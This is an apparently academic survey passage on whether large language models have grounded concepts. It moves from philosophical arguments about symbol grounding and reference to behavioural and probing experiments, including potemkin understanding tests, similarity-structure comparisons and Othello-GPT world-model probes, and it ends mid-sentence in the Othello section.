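Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the argument to language models in 2020. In their story, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a very intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the people. Then the other person invents a catapult and writes about it. Bender and Koller claim that the octopus will not understand the message, because it has no way to connect the words with ropes, wood or anything else on land. Their premises are that meaning is a relation between words and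 something outside them, and that text contains only the words.

The fact that today's chatbots can discuss catapults at length doesn't refute Bender and Koller, since people have written a great deal about catapults. A better reply is that text carries information about whatever led people to write it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see, but they don't decide whether it would represent the catapult. If the octopus can predict what people will write about the catapult, it has information about the catapult, but we can't tell from the story what is going on inside the octopus.

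A language model's vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols in a knowledge base. The symbol for red is no more like the symbol for orange than like the symbol for Tuesday, but a model's vectors for "red" and "orange" are close together because people use the two words in similar ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, but they think Harnad's problem still arises in a new form, the vector grounding problem, because vectors can be related to one another in the right ways without being about anything.

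### Meaning as a place in a web

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that meaning doesn't depend on a connection with things. People have the concept of a perpetual motion machine, though no such machine exists. On this view, called conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to other concepts. For example, a perpetual motion machine is a machine that would run forever without fuel, and the laws of physics rule it out. People who have these concepts wrote the text that language models learn from, so the text contains a lot of evidence about how the concepts are related.

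Millière and Buckner raise several objections. The most pressing is that two words can often occur together without one implying the other. The word "penguin" often appears near both "bird" and "Antarctica", but if Percy is a penguin, he must be a bird and need not live in Antarctica. Someone who has the concept of a penguin treats these two links differently, while a model that had learned only which words occur together would not. Ned Block, who developed a version of the theory in the 1980s, also thought that a concept's role should extend from perception to action, but a model that only reads and writes text does not perceive or act in any ordinary sense.

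The objection about co-occurrence is an objection to how models are trained. Millière and Buckner themselves warn against the "redescription fallacy" of concluding that because developers trained a model to predict words, it does nothing else. The networks that learned to trace variables through a program were also trained on prediction, and they learned more than which symbols occur together. An experiment can show whether a particular model treats "bird" and "Antarctica" differently.

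Another problem with the web of concepts is that it can leave open what a word refers to, and no experiment on the model would change that. On a planet that was an exact mirror image of Earth, people's hearts would be on the right and most people would write with their left hand. If its inhabitants spoke as we do, except that they used "left" for the side we call right and "right" for the side we call left, they too would write that the heart is on the left and that most people are right-handed. Their libraries would be word for word the same as ours, and the same training would produce the same model from either, so nothing in the web of words determines which side "left" refers to.

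Nissani (2025) makes a much more sweeping argument of this kind in *Large Language Models Understanding*. Nissani describes a language as a mapping from concepts to words. In this account, a speaker learns the concepts, the mapping and the probability of each word in each context, but a language model learns only the probabilities.

Nissani then imagines two communities in different worlds that share no concepts but happen to use nearly the same words with nearly the same probabilities. A model trained on one community's text couldn't tell which community's concepts the words expressed, so Nissani concludes that the model understands nothing.

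But Nissani gives little reason to think that there could be two such communities. He relies on the principle that whatever exists is possible, but the existence of certain probabilities in our world doesn't show that they could occur in a world with nothing in common with ours. The mirror planet avoids this difficulty, but it leaves only the meanings of "left" and "right" in doubt. Even if Nissani's communities were possible, they would show only that word statistics don't determine what words refer to, and something else might, such as which world the text came from.

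### Reference inherited from the writers

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that what a word refers to can depend on its history. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still use the name to talk about him, although thousands of other people fit that description. The name refers to him because it reached the speaker through a chain of people that leads back to someone naming him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply the same idea to language models. If a model counts as part of our linguistic community, its words refer to what ours do, even if it has little information about those things. The word "left" from the model trained on Earth's libraries would then refer to our left, because people on Earth wrote the books.

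Kripke added a condition, though. A speaker has to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I am no longer talking about the emperor. It is unclear whether a language model can have an intention like this. Millière and Buckner describe several ways around the problem:

- Koch argues that a model doesn't need the intention, because its design does the same job. Developers build models to continue the patterns in human text, which keeps the words tied to their past use.
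- Pepp drops the condition altogether. Children, and people who blurt out a name without meaning to, manage to refer to things, so mechanical repetition may be enough.
- Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to other technologies for passing on culture. A model's words have meaning because the human writing it learned from does.

New names are a problem for all three. A language model can draw a picture with keyboard characters and make up names for the picture's parts, and those names have no history for the model to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald respond that we can credit a model with intentions if doing so best explains what it does. Pepp suggests that the model may need only a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind.

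This debate is mostly about the words a model produces, but words can refer to things even if whatever produced them has no concepts. When a photocopier copies a page about penguins, the words on the copy are about penguins. The entries in a knowledge base also get their reference from the people who typed them, and Harnad wanted to avoid this dependence on people. To find out whether the model itself has a concept of penguins, we need to know what its internal states are about.

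### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask this question about internal states. They begin by separating five things that people call grounding:

- *Sensorimotor grounding* links a representation to sights, sounds and movements as the system represents them.
- *Relational grounding* links it to other words or concepts, as in Piantadosi and Hill's web.
- *Communicative grounding* links it to what speakers have come to share by talking to each other.
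- *Epistemic grounding* links it to a knowledge base.
- *Referential grounding* links it to the thing in the world that it is about.

Only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, since the other kinds link representations to more representations. Connecting a language model to a knowledge base can improve the model's answers, but it can't explain how "penguin" comes to be about penguins, because the knowledge base's entry for penguins needs the same explanation. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but denies that Coelho Mollo and Millière have shown how a language model can have it.

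The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to represent a thing. The state must carry information about the thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it for carrying that information. Both conditions are familiar from the example of the frog's fly detector.

They argue that text is enough to meet the first condition. People write what they do about penguins partly because of what penguins are like, so the patterns in their writing carry information about penguins. This connection is indirect, but most of us are connected to quarks and ancient cities only through books, diagrams and what other people tell us. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a state can represent something that doesn't cause it. For example, a low barometer reading represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

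The condition about selection is harder to meet. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that a model trained only to continue text has the function of tracking words, and that its internal states therefore represent words and not things. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could answer many trivia questions. If it correctly answered which king of England came before John, it might represent the fact that John succeeded Richard I, or only the fact that people often write sentences to that effect. Butlin preferred the second explanation, partly because he expected such a model to repeat common misconceptions.

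Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that after training a chatbot to predict text, developers fine-tune it, or train it further, in part to give accurate answers. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is. If fine-tuning keeps an internal state because it helps the model give true answers about penguins, then that state has the function of carrying information about penguins. Butlin could accept much of this, because he thought a medical chatbot whose job is to diagnose patients could represent skin and rashes.

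The main disagreement is over whether text prediction alone can give a model concepts of things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it may sometimes be enough, for example when a model has to keep track of a game board to predict the next move. Goldstein and Levinstein go further and argue that representing the world is a good way to predict text in general, since a model that represented some physics would be better at predicting a physics textbook.

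I find this persuasive as far as it goes.

 

Natural selection rewards only survival and offspring, but nobody concludes that the frog's detector represents offspring. In the same way, a model's states can help it predict words by representing something other than words. But a model that tracked the facts about penguins would predict text less well wherever the writers were wrong about them, so training on text alone favours what people write over what is true. Fine-tuning can reverse this only if the people who judge the answers know more than the writers did. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is therefore strongest for things people can easily check, such as whether penguins fly, and weakest where the judges share the writers' mistakes.

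*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about things, not that the model understands them or has a mind. This still matters because Fodor and Millikan thought that the most basic fact about a concept is what it refers to. But the model's concepts need not be like ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that, because a model's training is so unlike a human life, its internal states might track features of the world that match no human concept. A state that responds to penguins, for example, might be about some wider or stranger category that is useful for answering questions.

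### Images and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a robot body would not be enough to solve the grounding problem. They explain why with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person sees, hears and feels, and every movement they make. Scientists fit millions of people with one at birth and train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds of a life from what came before, just as a language model predicts the next word.

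This network would have much richer information than any language model, including the sensory detail that text leaves out, but it would still learn only from recordings of other people's contact with the world. If learning from a record prevents a language model's states from being about things, it prevents this network's states from being about them too. Images and movements are therefore not sufficient for grounding. They are also not necessary if fine-tuning on accurate answers can ground a model that has only seen text.

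By the same reasoning, a model that takes in images may represent only patterns of pixels, unless its training gave its states the function of tracking what is in the pictures. Attaching a language model to a robot to translate commands doesn't change what the model's states are about. But Coelho Mollo and Millière think some newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are more interesting cases. Their developers train them on images, language and movement together, and training keeps some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. This link between state and success is what matters, and a body can provide it but doesn't guarantee it.

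This puts Coelho Mollo and Millière at odds with one of Goldstein and Levinstein's replies to the sceptics. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that many current models process images as well as text, so an argument that applies only to text-trained models would have limited force. That is a fair reply to sceptics who think models lack sensory input, but it doesn't address the view that they lack the right kind of training.

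### Checking models against theories of representation

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take a condition from each of the main theories of representation and look for evidence that language models meet these conditions.

| Kind of theory | What it requires | Evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein offer |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Internal states carry information about the world | Probes can read the position on the board from a model trained on moves in the game Othello |
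| Causal | Those states affect what the system does | Changing the state for a square changes the moves that the model predicts |
| Folk-psychological | The states work together as in ordinary reasoning | Some models reason correctly about cases that were not in their training data |
| Structural | Relations between the states mirror relations between things | GPT-3 learned to apply words for colors and directions from a few examples |
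| Functional | A process of selection produced the states | Training keeps the weights that reduce the model's errors |

The experiment on directions shows what Goldstein and Levinstein mean by structure. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. After seeing examples only from the north and east, the model could also answer correctly about the south and west. This suggests that it had already learned how the four directions are related and needed only a few examples to apply them to the grid. But Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that structure alone doesn't determine what a state is about, since different things can be related in the same way, as with left and right on the mirror planet.

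They conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. The case for representation is less complete than it looks in the table. Much of the evidence for the first two conditions comes from a small model trained on Othello, while the evidence about structure comes from GPT-3. To show that a language model represents penguins, one would want a single state in a single model that met all the conditions. Othello is also an unusually favorable case, because the moves fully determine the position on the board, whereas no collection of text fully determines the facts about penguins. The claim that training selects for lower error also leaves open Butlin's question of whether the states have the function of tracking things or only words.

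According to Millière and Buckner, Lisa Titus argued in 2024 that the behaviour of language models is best explained by their sensitivity to statistical properties of text, not to what the text means. Changing a model's internal state and seeing its output change does not rule this out, because the state might track a statistical pattern. Cases where the facts and the usual wording point to different answers would provide more useful evidence. If a model's internal state matched the facts in such cases, and its answers depended on that state, Titus's explanation would be harder to defend.

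### What researchers believe

In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 people who work on language processing whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Nissani cites the survey as evidence of a roughly equal split, but it took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it reveals little about what researchers think of current models. The question also left respondents to decide what counts as non-trivial, so someone who agreed with Piantadosi and Hill might have said yes and someone who agreed with Harnad might have said no, even if they agreed about what a model could do.

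## Behavioural tests and comparisons with people

Most tests of language models work like school exams, in which a teacher judges from students' answers whether they have grasped a concept. The value of these tests depends on how much a right or wrong answer reveals about the model.

### What right and wrong answers are worth

A model can answer a question correctly from memory. If a biology quiz and its answer key are both online, they may be in the model's training data, and its score is then weak evidence about its concept of a penguin. Researchers call this contamination. It is hard to rule out because training sets are huge and many developers keep theirs private.

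A model can also answer correctly by using a shallow cue, a feature of the question that tends to accompany the correct answer but isn't the reason it is correct. The small transformer that learned to trace variables relied for a while on the digit in the first line of each program. With this shortcut, it would have scored perfectly on a test where that digit was always the answer.

Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because a model may have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker does with that knowledge. Someone who knows how to multiply can still get 47 × 86 wrong when tired. Similarly, a language model's answers can depend on the wording of the prompt and on whether it is allowed to write out its reasoning first.

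*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Models often did better when asked directly about a character's state of mind than when they had to apply that knowledge to a further question, though the size of the gap varied a lot between models and tests. Better prompts and worked examples recovered part of the loss without any change to the weights, which suggests that some of the errors were failures to use an ability the models already had. But a worked example can also teach a new skill, so success after help doesn't prove that the ability was there before.

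### Defining a concept and failing to use it

People who can define a concept can usually use it, and exams rely on this. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model may be able to define a concept without being able to use it. They name this failure after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

Their formal argument starts with all the strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and possible haikus. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function *f* that gives each string a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. People have various others, but only a limited number, because they misunderstand things in predictable ways. Call the set of human interpretations *F<sub>h</sub>*. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings *S*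 such that

if *f* is in *F<sub>h</sub>* and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

Suppose that people only ever have one of three ideas of a haiku: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, three lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any three short lines. Then asking whether a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku is enough to test them, because only people with the correct idea will say no. But a model might have a fourth idea that no person has, and pass this test while wrongly accepting a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 6 syllables. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but doesn't have the correct interpretation, *f*\*.

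An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do. This argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that any model has potemkin understanding, so Mancoridis and colleagues ran an experiment to test for it.

They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The keystone for each was its definition. Seven models defined all 32, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, in three kinds of task:

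- *Classification*: say whether an example is a true instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
- *Generation*: produce an instance that meets extra constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- *Editing*: change something so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for example by filling a gap in a haiku.

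The published failure rates for classification are twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing gives a rate of 1. The first column of the table gives the share of wrong answers itself, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Model | Wrong in classification | Wrong in generation | Wrong in editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
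| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

In one example, the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, as in lines that end with "snow", "sea", "blow" and "free". GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, but when it had to write in it, it produced words that don't rhyme. When the researchers asked about the result, it correctly answered that the words don't rhyme.

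GPT-4o had enough information about sounds to reject its own rhyme, so reading tokens rather than hearing sounds can't fully explain its rhyming errors. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, did no better than DeepSeek-V3 in generation and worse in editing. This is evidence against a more plausible explanation, that models make these errors because they have to answer at once and can't revise as a poet does.

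### How much the failures show

*Potemkin Understanding* claims that such combinations of answers are irreconcilable with any answer a human would give. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also complains that the paper has no human baseline and that doubling the error rates makes the results look worse. The post overcorrects by also halving the rates for generation and editing, which were never doubled. The missing baseline is the more serious complaint. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the tasks to a group of people.

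People would clearly find some of the tasks easy. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but then failed to give a possible length for the remaining side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any number between 5 and 9 would have been correct.

Other tasks require much more than knowing the concept. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. To show that it could use this idea, a model had to fill in a 3 × 3 table of payoffs, without repeating a number, so that exactly a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal. A person who knew the definition might need several attempts. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of psychological biases. The differences between individual models are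 also uncertain because the generation task had only one response for each model and concept.

The labels are another weakness. For psychological biases, the correct classification was the majority view of three psychologists on whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism". Models did worst here, disagreeing with the majority in 31% to 41% of cases. In game theory, where the answer can be calculated, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of examples.

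Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a definition alone is too easy a keystone. They also required a model to classify up to four examples correctly, then checked whether it got all ten further examples right. According to the conference version of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, the average success rate rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples. Ten correct answers in a row is a hard standard. If answers are independent, a model that is right 85% of the time will meet it only about 20% of the time (0.85<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.20), and a success rate of 0.40 corresponds to about 91% accuracy on each question.

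A model that fails to use a concept might have no stable idea of it, or a consistent but wrong one, like someone who thinks haikus have 5, 8 and 5 syllables. To tell these apart, the researchers asked nine models to produce true and false instances of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether the examples it had produced were instances. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 in about 31%. OpenAI's o3-mini, another model that reasons before answering, did so in fewer than 2%. Such frequent contradictions are hard to reconcile with GPT-4o using a single representation of each concept for both writing and judging, but not all language models contradict themselves this often.

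In a further test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers, and the grades were wrong in 31% of cases. In one example, Claude wrote a question about a family reunion where one guest tells another, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." Claude answered that the two guests were third cousins and later marked this wrong. The answer was right, because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both guests, which makes the guests third cousins. Many people who can define a second cousin would also get this question wrong.

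### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the define-then-use experiment on models from 2026. The closest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreed with their own earlier outputs on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 on examples they had written to be valid and 0.67 on examples they had written to be invalid. Agreement varied greatly with the task. GPT-4o, among the least coherent models in the earlier study, was close to perfect on several of the new tests. How coherent a model looks therefore depends heavily on which concepts it has to use and how researchers ask about them.

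A consistent model can also be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' consistency with how often they repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, though, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. One possible explanation is that some models tend to approve whatever they are shown, which would make them look consistent and also lead them to accept mistakes. The study did not fully separate this tendency from real consistency.

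Other work from 2026 finds that stating and applying knowledge still come apart, by amounts that depend on the model:

- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about human rights in people's everyday lives. All of them scored higher on understanding a person's situation than on reasoning about what it allowed the person to do. The drop averaged 24%, but it was only 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, against 28% to 37% for the four weakest models.
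- *KLEAR* (2026) used questions in Korean that needed the same knowledge but were progressively harder to apply it to. For three Korean models, failures of application made up 37% of failures at the easiest level and 77% at the hardest. When the researchers supplied the knowledge, accuracy at the hardest level still ranged from 63% to 94% across eight models.
- *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models noticed when a term appeared in the wrong context, but often misjudged definitions that kept the context right and got the relations between ideas wrong. They also rejected some correct definitions.

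*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that such gaps come from the architecture, because language models have separate, uncoordinated pathways for explaining a procedure and carrying it out. The gap nearly disappears in GPT-6.1-sol, which makes a fixed architectural limit less likely, at least for the kind of reasoning that HEARSAYBENCH tests. The gap matters here because a concept should be usable in many tasks, and a model that can only recite a definition has very little of the concept. But most of these models use most of the concepts correctly most of the time, and an occasional lapse doesn't mean that a model lacks a concept, just as it wouldn't for a person.

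### Finding a concept from its description

Researchers can compare the pattern of a model's responses or activations with data from people, instead of marking its answers. One way to begin is with a reverse dictionary, which takes a description and returns the word for it. "Earth's natural satellite" should return "moon", and so should "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", although the two descriptions share no words. The task therefore tests whether a system can recognise one thing under different descriptions.

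Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave this task to Llama 3 70B, using descriptions of everyday objects from the THINGS database. When the prompt included one example of a description and its word, the model produced exactly the expected word 79.5% of the time. This rose to 89.5% with 24 examples, and further examples barely helped.

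To check whether the model was only copying, the researchers put a misleading example in the prompt that paired the description they were about to ask about with a capital letter or an unrelated word. When this was the only example, the model repeated the false label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly ignored the false label and gave the right word, having inferred from those examples what kind of answer was required. This is good evidence against copying from the prompt, but the model could still have memorised the descriptions from dictionaries in its training data. Plain memorisation is less likely because the researchers got similar results with several different descriptions of the same concept. Scrambling the word order also made the model's answers worse.

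Models do less well when the clues are sparse. In the board game Concept, players guess an idea from a few hints. *Do You Get the Hint?* (2025) found that people beat all seven models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini. When both a model and the people found the answer, the model generally needed fewer guesses. But models often kept to their first interpretation of the hints when it was wrong, while people were better at starting again. This looks more like a weakness in searching for the concept than a lack of it, since a player who knows what a penguin is can still fail to guess "penguin" from the hints.

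### How to compare two similarity structures

People think of robins and penguins as more alike than robins and salmon. The distances between a model's vectors for the three words give a second set of similarities. Representational similarity analysis compares the two sets, since researchers can't compare a model's vectors with a person's thoughts number by number.

Suppose people rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10, and a researcher measures how close the model's vectors are on a scale that goes up to 1:

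| Pair | People's rating | Closeness of the model's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin | 7 | 0.8 |
| Penguin and salmon | 4 | 0.5 |
| Robin and salmon | 1 | 0.2 |

The two columns use different scales, but they rise and fall together, so their correlation is 1. The calculation is the same for the 1,854 objects in THINGS, which form about 1.7 million pairs.

Xu and colleagues used this method to compare Llama's similarity structure across prompts and with that of other models. The structure after one example in the prompt had a correlation of 0.80 with the structure after 120 examples, and after 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. So the relations among Llama's concepts stay much the same while the surrounding text changes. Across dozens of other models, those whose structure was more like Llama's also did better on tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation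 of 0.83. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared structure matters for behaviour. But it may just reflect size and training data, because larger, better-trained models tend both to resemble Llama more and to do better on almost everything.

A match between structures doesn't show that a model uses the structure. In the table, the researcher calculated how close the vectors are, but the model's later layers may not depend on that closeness. To meet the use condition, the researcher would have to move the vector for "penguin" closer to the one for "salmon" and check whether the model's answers changed accordingly.

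A match also doesn't show that two systems represent the same things. For example, three towns could lie on a straight road, with the second 3 kilometres from the first and the third 6 kilometres beyond that. If similarity is 10 minus the distance, the three pairs of towns score 7, 4 and 1, the same as the birds and the fish. A map of the road would match people's judgments of the animals perfectly without being about animals. A larger set of objects makes such accidental matches much rarer, but, as in the mirror planet example, structure alone still doesn't determine what a system represents.

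### Choosing the odd one out

Collecting 1.7 million ratings would be tedious, and people may use the rating scale differently. Psychologists built the THINGS dataset with a simpler task, in which people see pictures of three objects and choose the one least like the other two. Given a robin, a penguin and a salmon, most would choose the salmon. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), 12,340 people made 4.7 million of these judgments. They cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets.

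A researcher can also get a choice from a model's vectors by finding the closest pair and counting the third object as the odd one out. Llama's vectors from the reverse-dictionary task predicted 52.4% of people's choices, compared with 33% for guessing. Vectors from FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, predicted 43.5%. People don't always agree, so no method could reach 100%. The people had also judged photographs, while Llama had only descriptions in words. On a separate set of word pairs, the correlation with people's similarity ratings was 0.78 for Llama and 0.46 for FastText.

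In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from a language model and from a model that also takes images. They then looked for a short list of numbers for each object that would predict the choices. Sixty-six numbers per object were enough, and many had a recognisable meaning, such as how much the object has to do with animals or food. The objects clustered in much the same way as they do for people.

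The 66 dimensions summarise the models' choices, so they describe behaviour and not necessarily anything inside the networks. A model might sort animals from foods without having one internal state for "animal". The same caution applies to the dimensions that psychologists derive from human choices. If concepts are abilities, however, the models' behaviour is still some evidence that they have concepts.

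### Senses and movement

People know flowers partly by smelling and picking them. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), Xu, Peng and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the reverse-dictionary study, asked how far a model can make up for the lack of such experience. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used, including how pleasant a thing is, how easy it is to imagine, and how much one experiences it through touch or by moving one's legs.

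The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 on the scales for emotion, mental imagery and general qualities such as size, but only 0.35 and 0.57 on the scales for the senses and movement. Both models passed 0.90 on pleasantness, for example, but reached only 0.38 and 0.58 on experience through the feet and legs. The human ratings are published, so they could have been in the training data. But memorisation does not easily explain the uneven results, because a model that had simply memorised the ratings should have matched people on the sensory scales too.

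GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales related to vision. Its correlation was 0.76 for visual experience, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5, and 0.91 for ease of imagining, compared with 0.26. The researchers link this improvement to GPT-4's training on images. Their evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI has published little about how the two models differ, and GPT-4 may have understood the instructions better.

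A weak match on the sensory scales shows that a model's concept of a flower differs from ours in some respects, but the model may still have one. People born blind can talk and reason about colour much as sighted people do, and few would deny that they have colour concepts. The scales also measure a model's statements about experience, which it can learn partly from people's descriptions.

Models also differ from people in how they describe abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of such concepts. The 21 models tested mentioned internal states, such as feelings, less often than people did, and other abstractions more often. Their lists correlated well with each other's but poorly with people's, and larger models did no better. The models did reasonably well when they rated concepts instead, and two of them had internal features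 that respond to the relevant kinds of property. The distinction between competence and performance therefore applies here as it does to the rhymes, since a model may encode a connection between, say, justice and anger that it doesn't mention when asked what justice is.

### Compression and typical members

People sort things into categories partly to save effort. Someone who hears that an animal is a bird can guess a lot about it without knowing the species. But a broad category loses detail, and a system that forms categories has to trade one off against the other. Chen Shani and colleagues measured this trade-off in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), with a score that is better when it is lower:

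*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × (average spread within the categories)

Here *I*(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information between an item *X* and its category *C*, and β sets how much the spread counts. Sorting eight equally common animals into two groups of four takes 1 bit, and sorting them into four groups of two takes 2 bits. The smaller groups need more bits but have less spread, because their members are more alike.

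The researchers took categories and ratings from classic experiments, including Rosch's, and compared them with groups that a clustering algorithm found in the models' word vectors. The groups matched the broad human categories well above chance. Birds, for example, tended to be grouped with other birds. By the score above, the models' groups were also more efficient than the human ones. But the vectors captured little of what makes one member of a category more typical than another. The distance from each animal's vector to the vector for "bird" was only weakly related to people's ratings of typicality.

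Some of the difference in efficiency may come from the method. The algorithm forms groups by keeping the spread within them small, which is one of the two things that improve the score, whereas people did not design categories such as birds to score well. Vectors for isolated words are also a poor guide to what a model can represent in context. Llama's vectors matched people's similarity ratings far better than FastText's fixed ones did, and the match improved with more examples in the prompt.

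People also use categories for purposes other than storing information compactly. Classing a penguin as a bird is useful to a vet, because its bones, eggs and diseases are those of a bird. A more compact scheme might put it elsewhere, since it swims like a seal and looks little like a robin.

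## Experiments on models trained in small, fully known worlds

Nobody can read all the text that a large language model learns from, or list all the facts behind it, so it is hard to tell whether a pattern inside the model matches the way things are, or whether a good answer came from memory. Some researchers avoid both problems by training a network from scratch only on data from a small invented world, such as a board game or a set of orbits. Because they know the world's exact rules and every training example, they can compare what the network learned with the truth and test it on cases they left out of training. The network that learned to trace variables through short programs came from an experiment of this kind.

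### A board game learned from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the game of Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the position depends on the whole history of the game.

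The researchers wrote each game as a list of squares, such as "C5". The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on the board except the middle four, which are occupied from the start. The lists didn't give the colour of the discs or indicate that the squares formed a grid. The researchers generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move.

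In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Small neural networks, used as more flexible probes, got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. These flexible probes got about 25% wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so they weren't computing the position on their own.

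*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, whereas Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. This encoding makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players, and the rule for trapping discs is the same for each.

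To find out whether the network uses this information, the researchers altered it. Suppose it is black's turn, with a black disc on D3, a white one on D4 and nothing on D5. Black can play D5, because that traps the white disc. If the disc on D4 were black, there would be nothing to trap, and D5 would be illegal unless it trapped a disc along some other line. Nanda and colleagues left the list of moves alone and changed only the activations, by adding a multiple of the direction *d* for "mine" at each layer:

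*x* → *x* + *αd*

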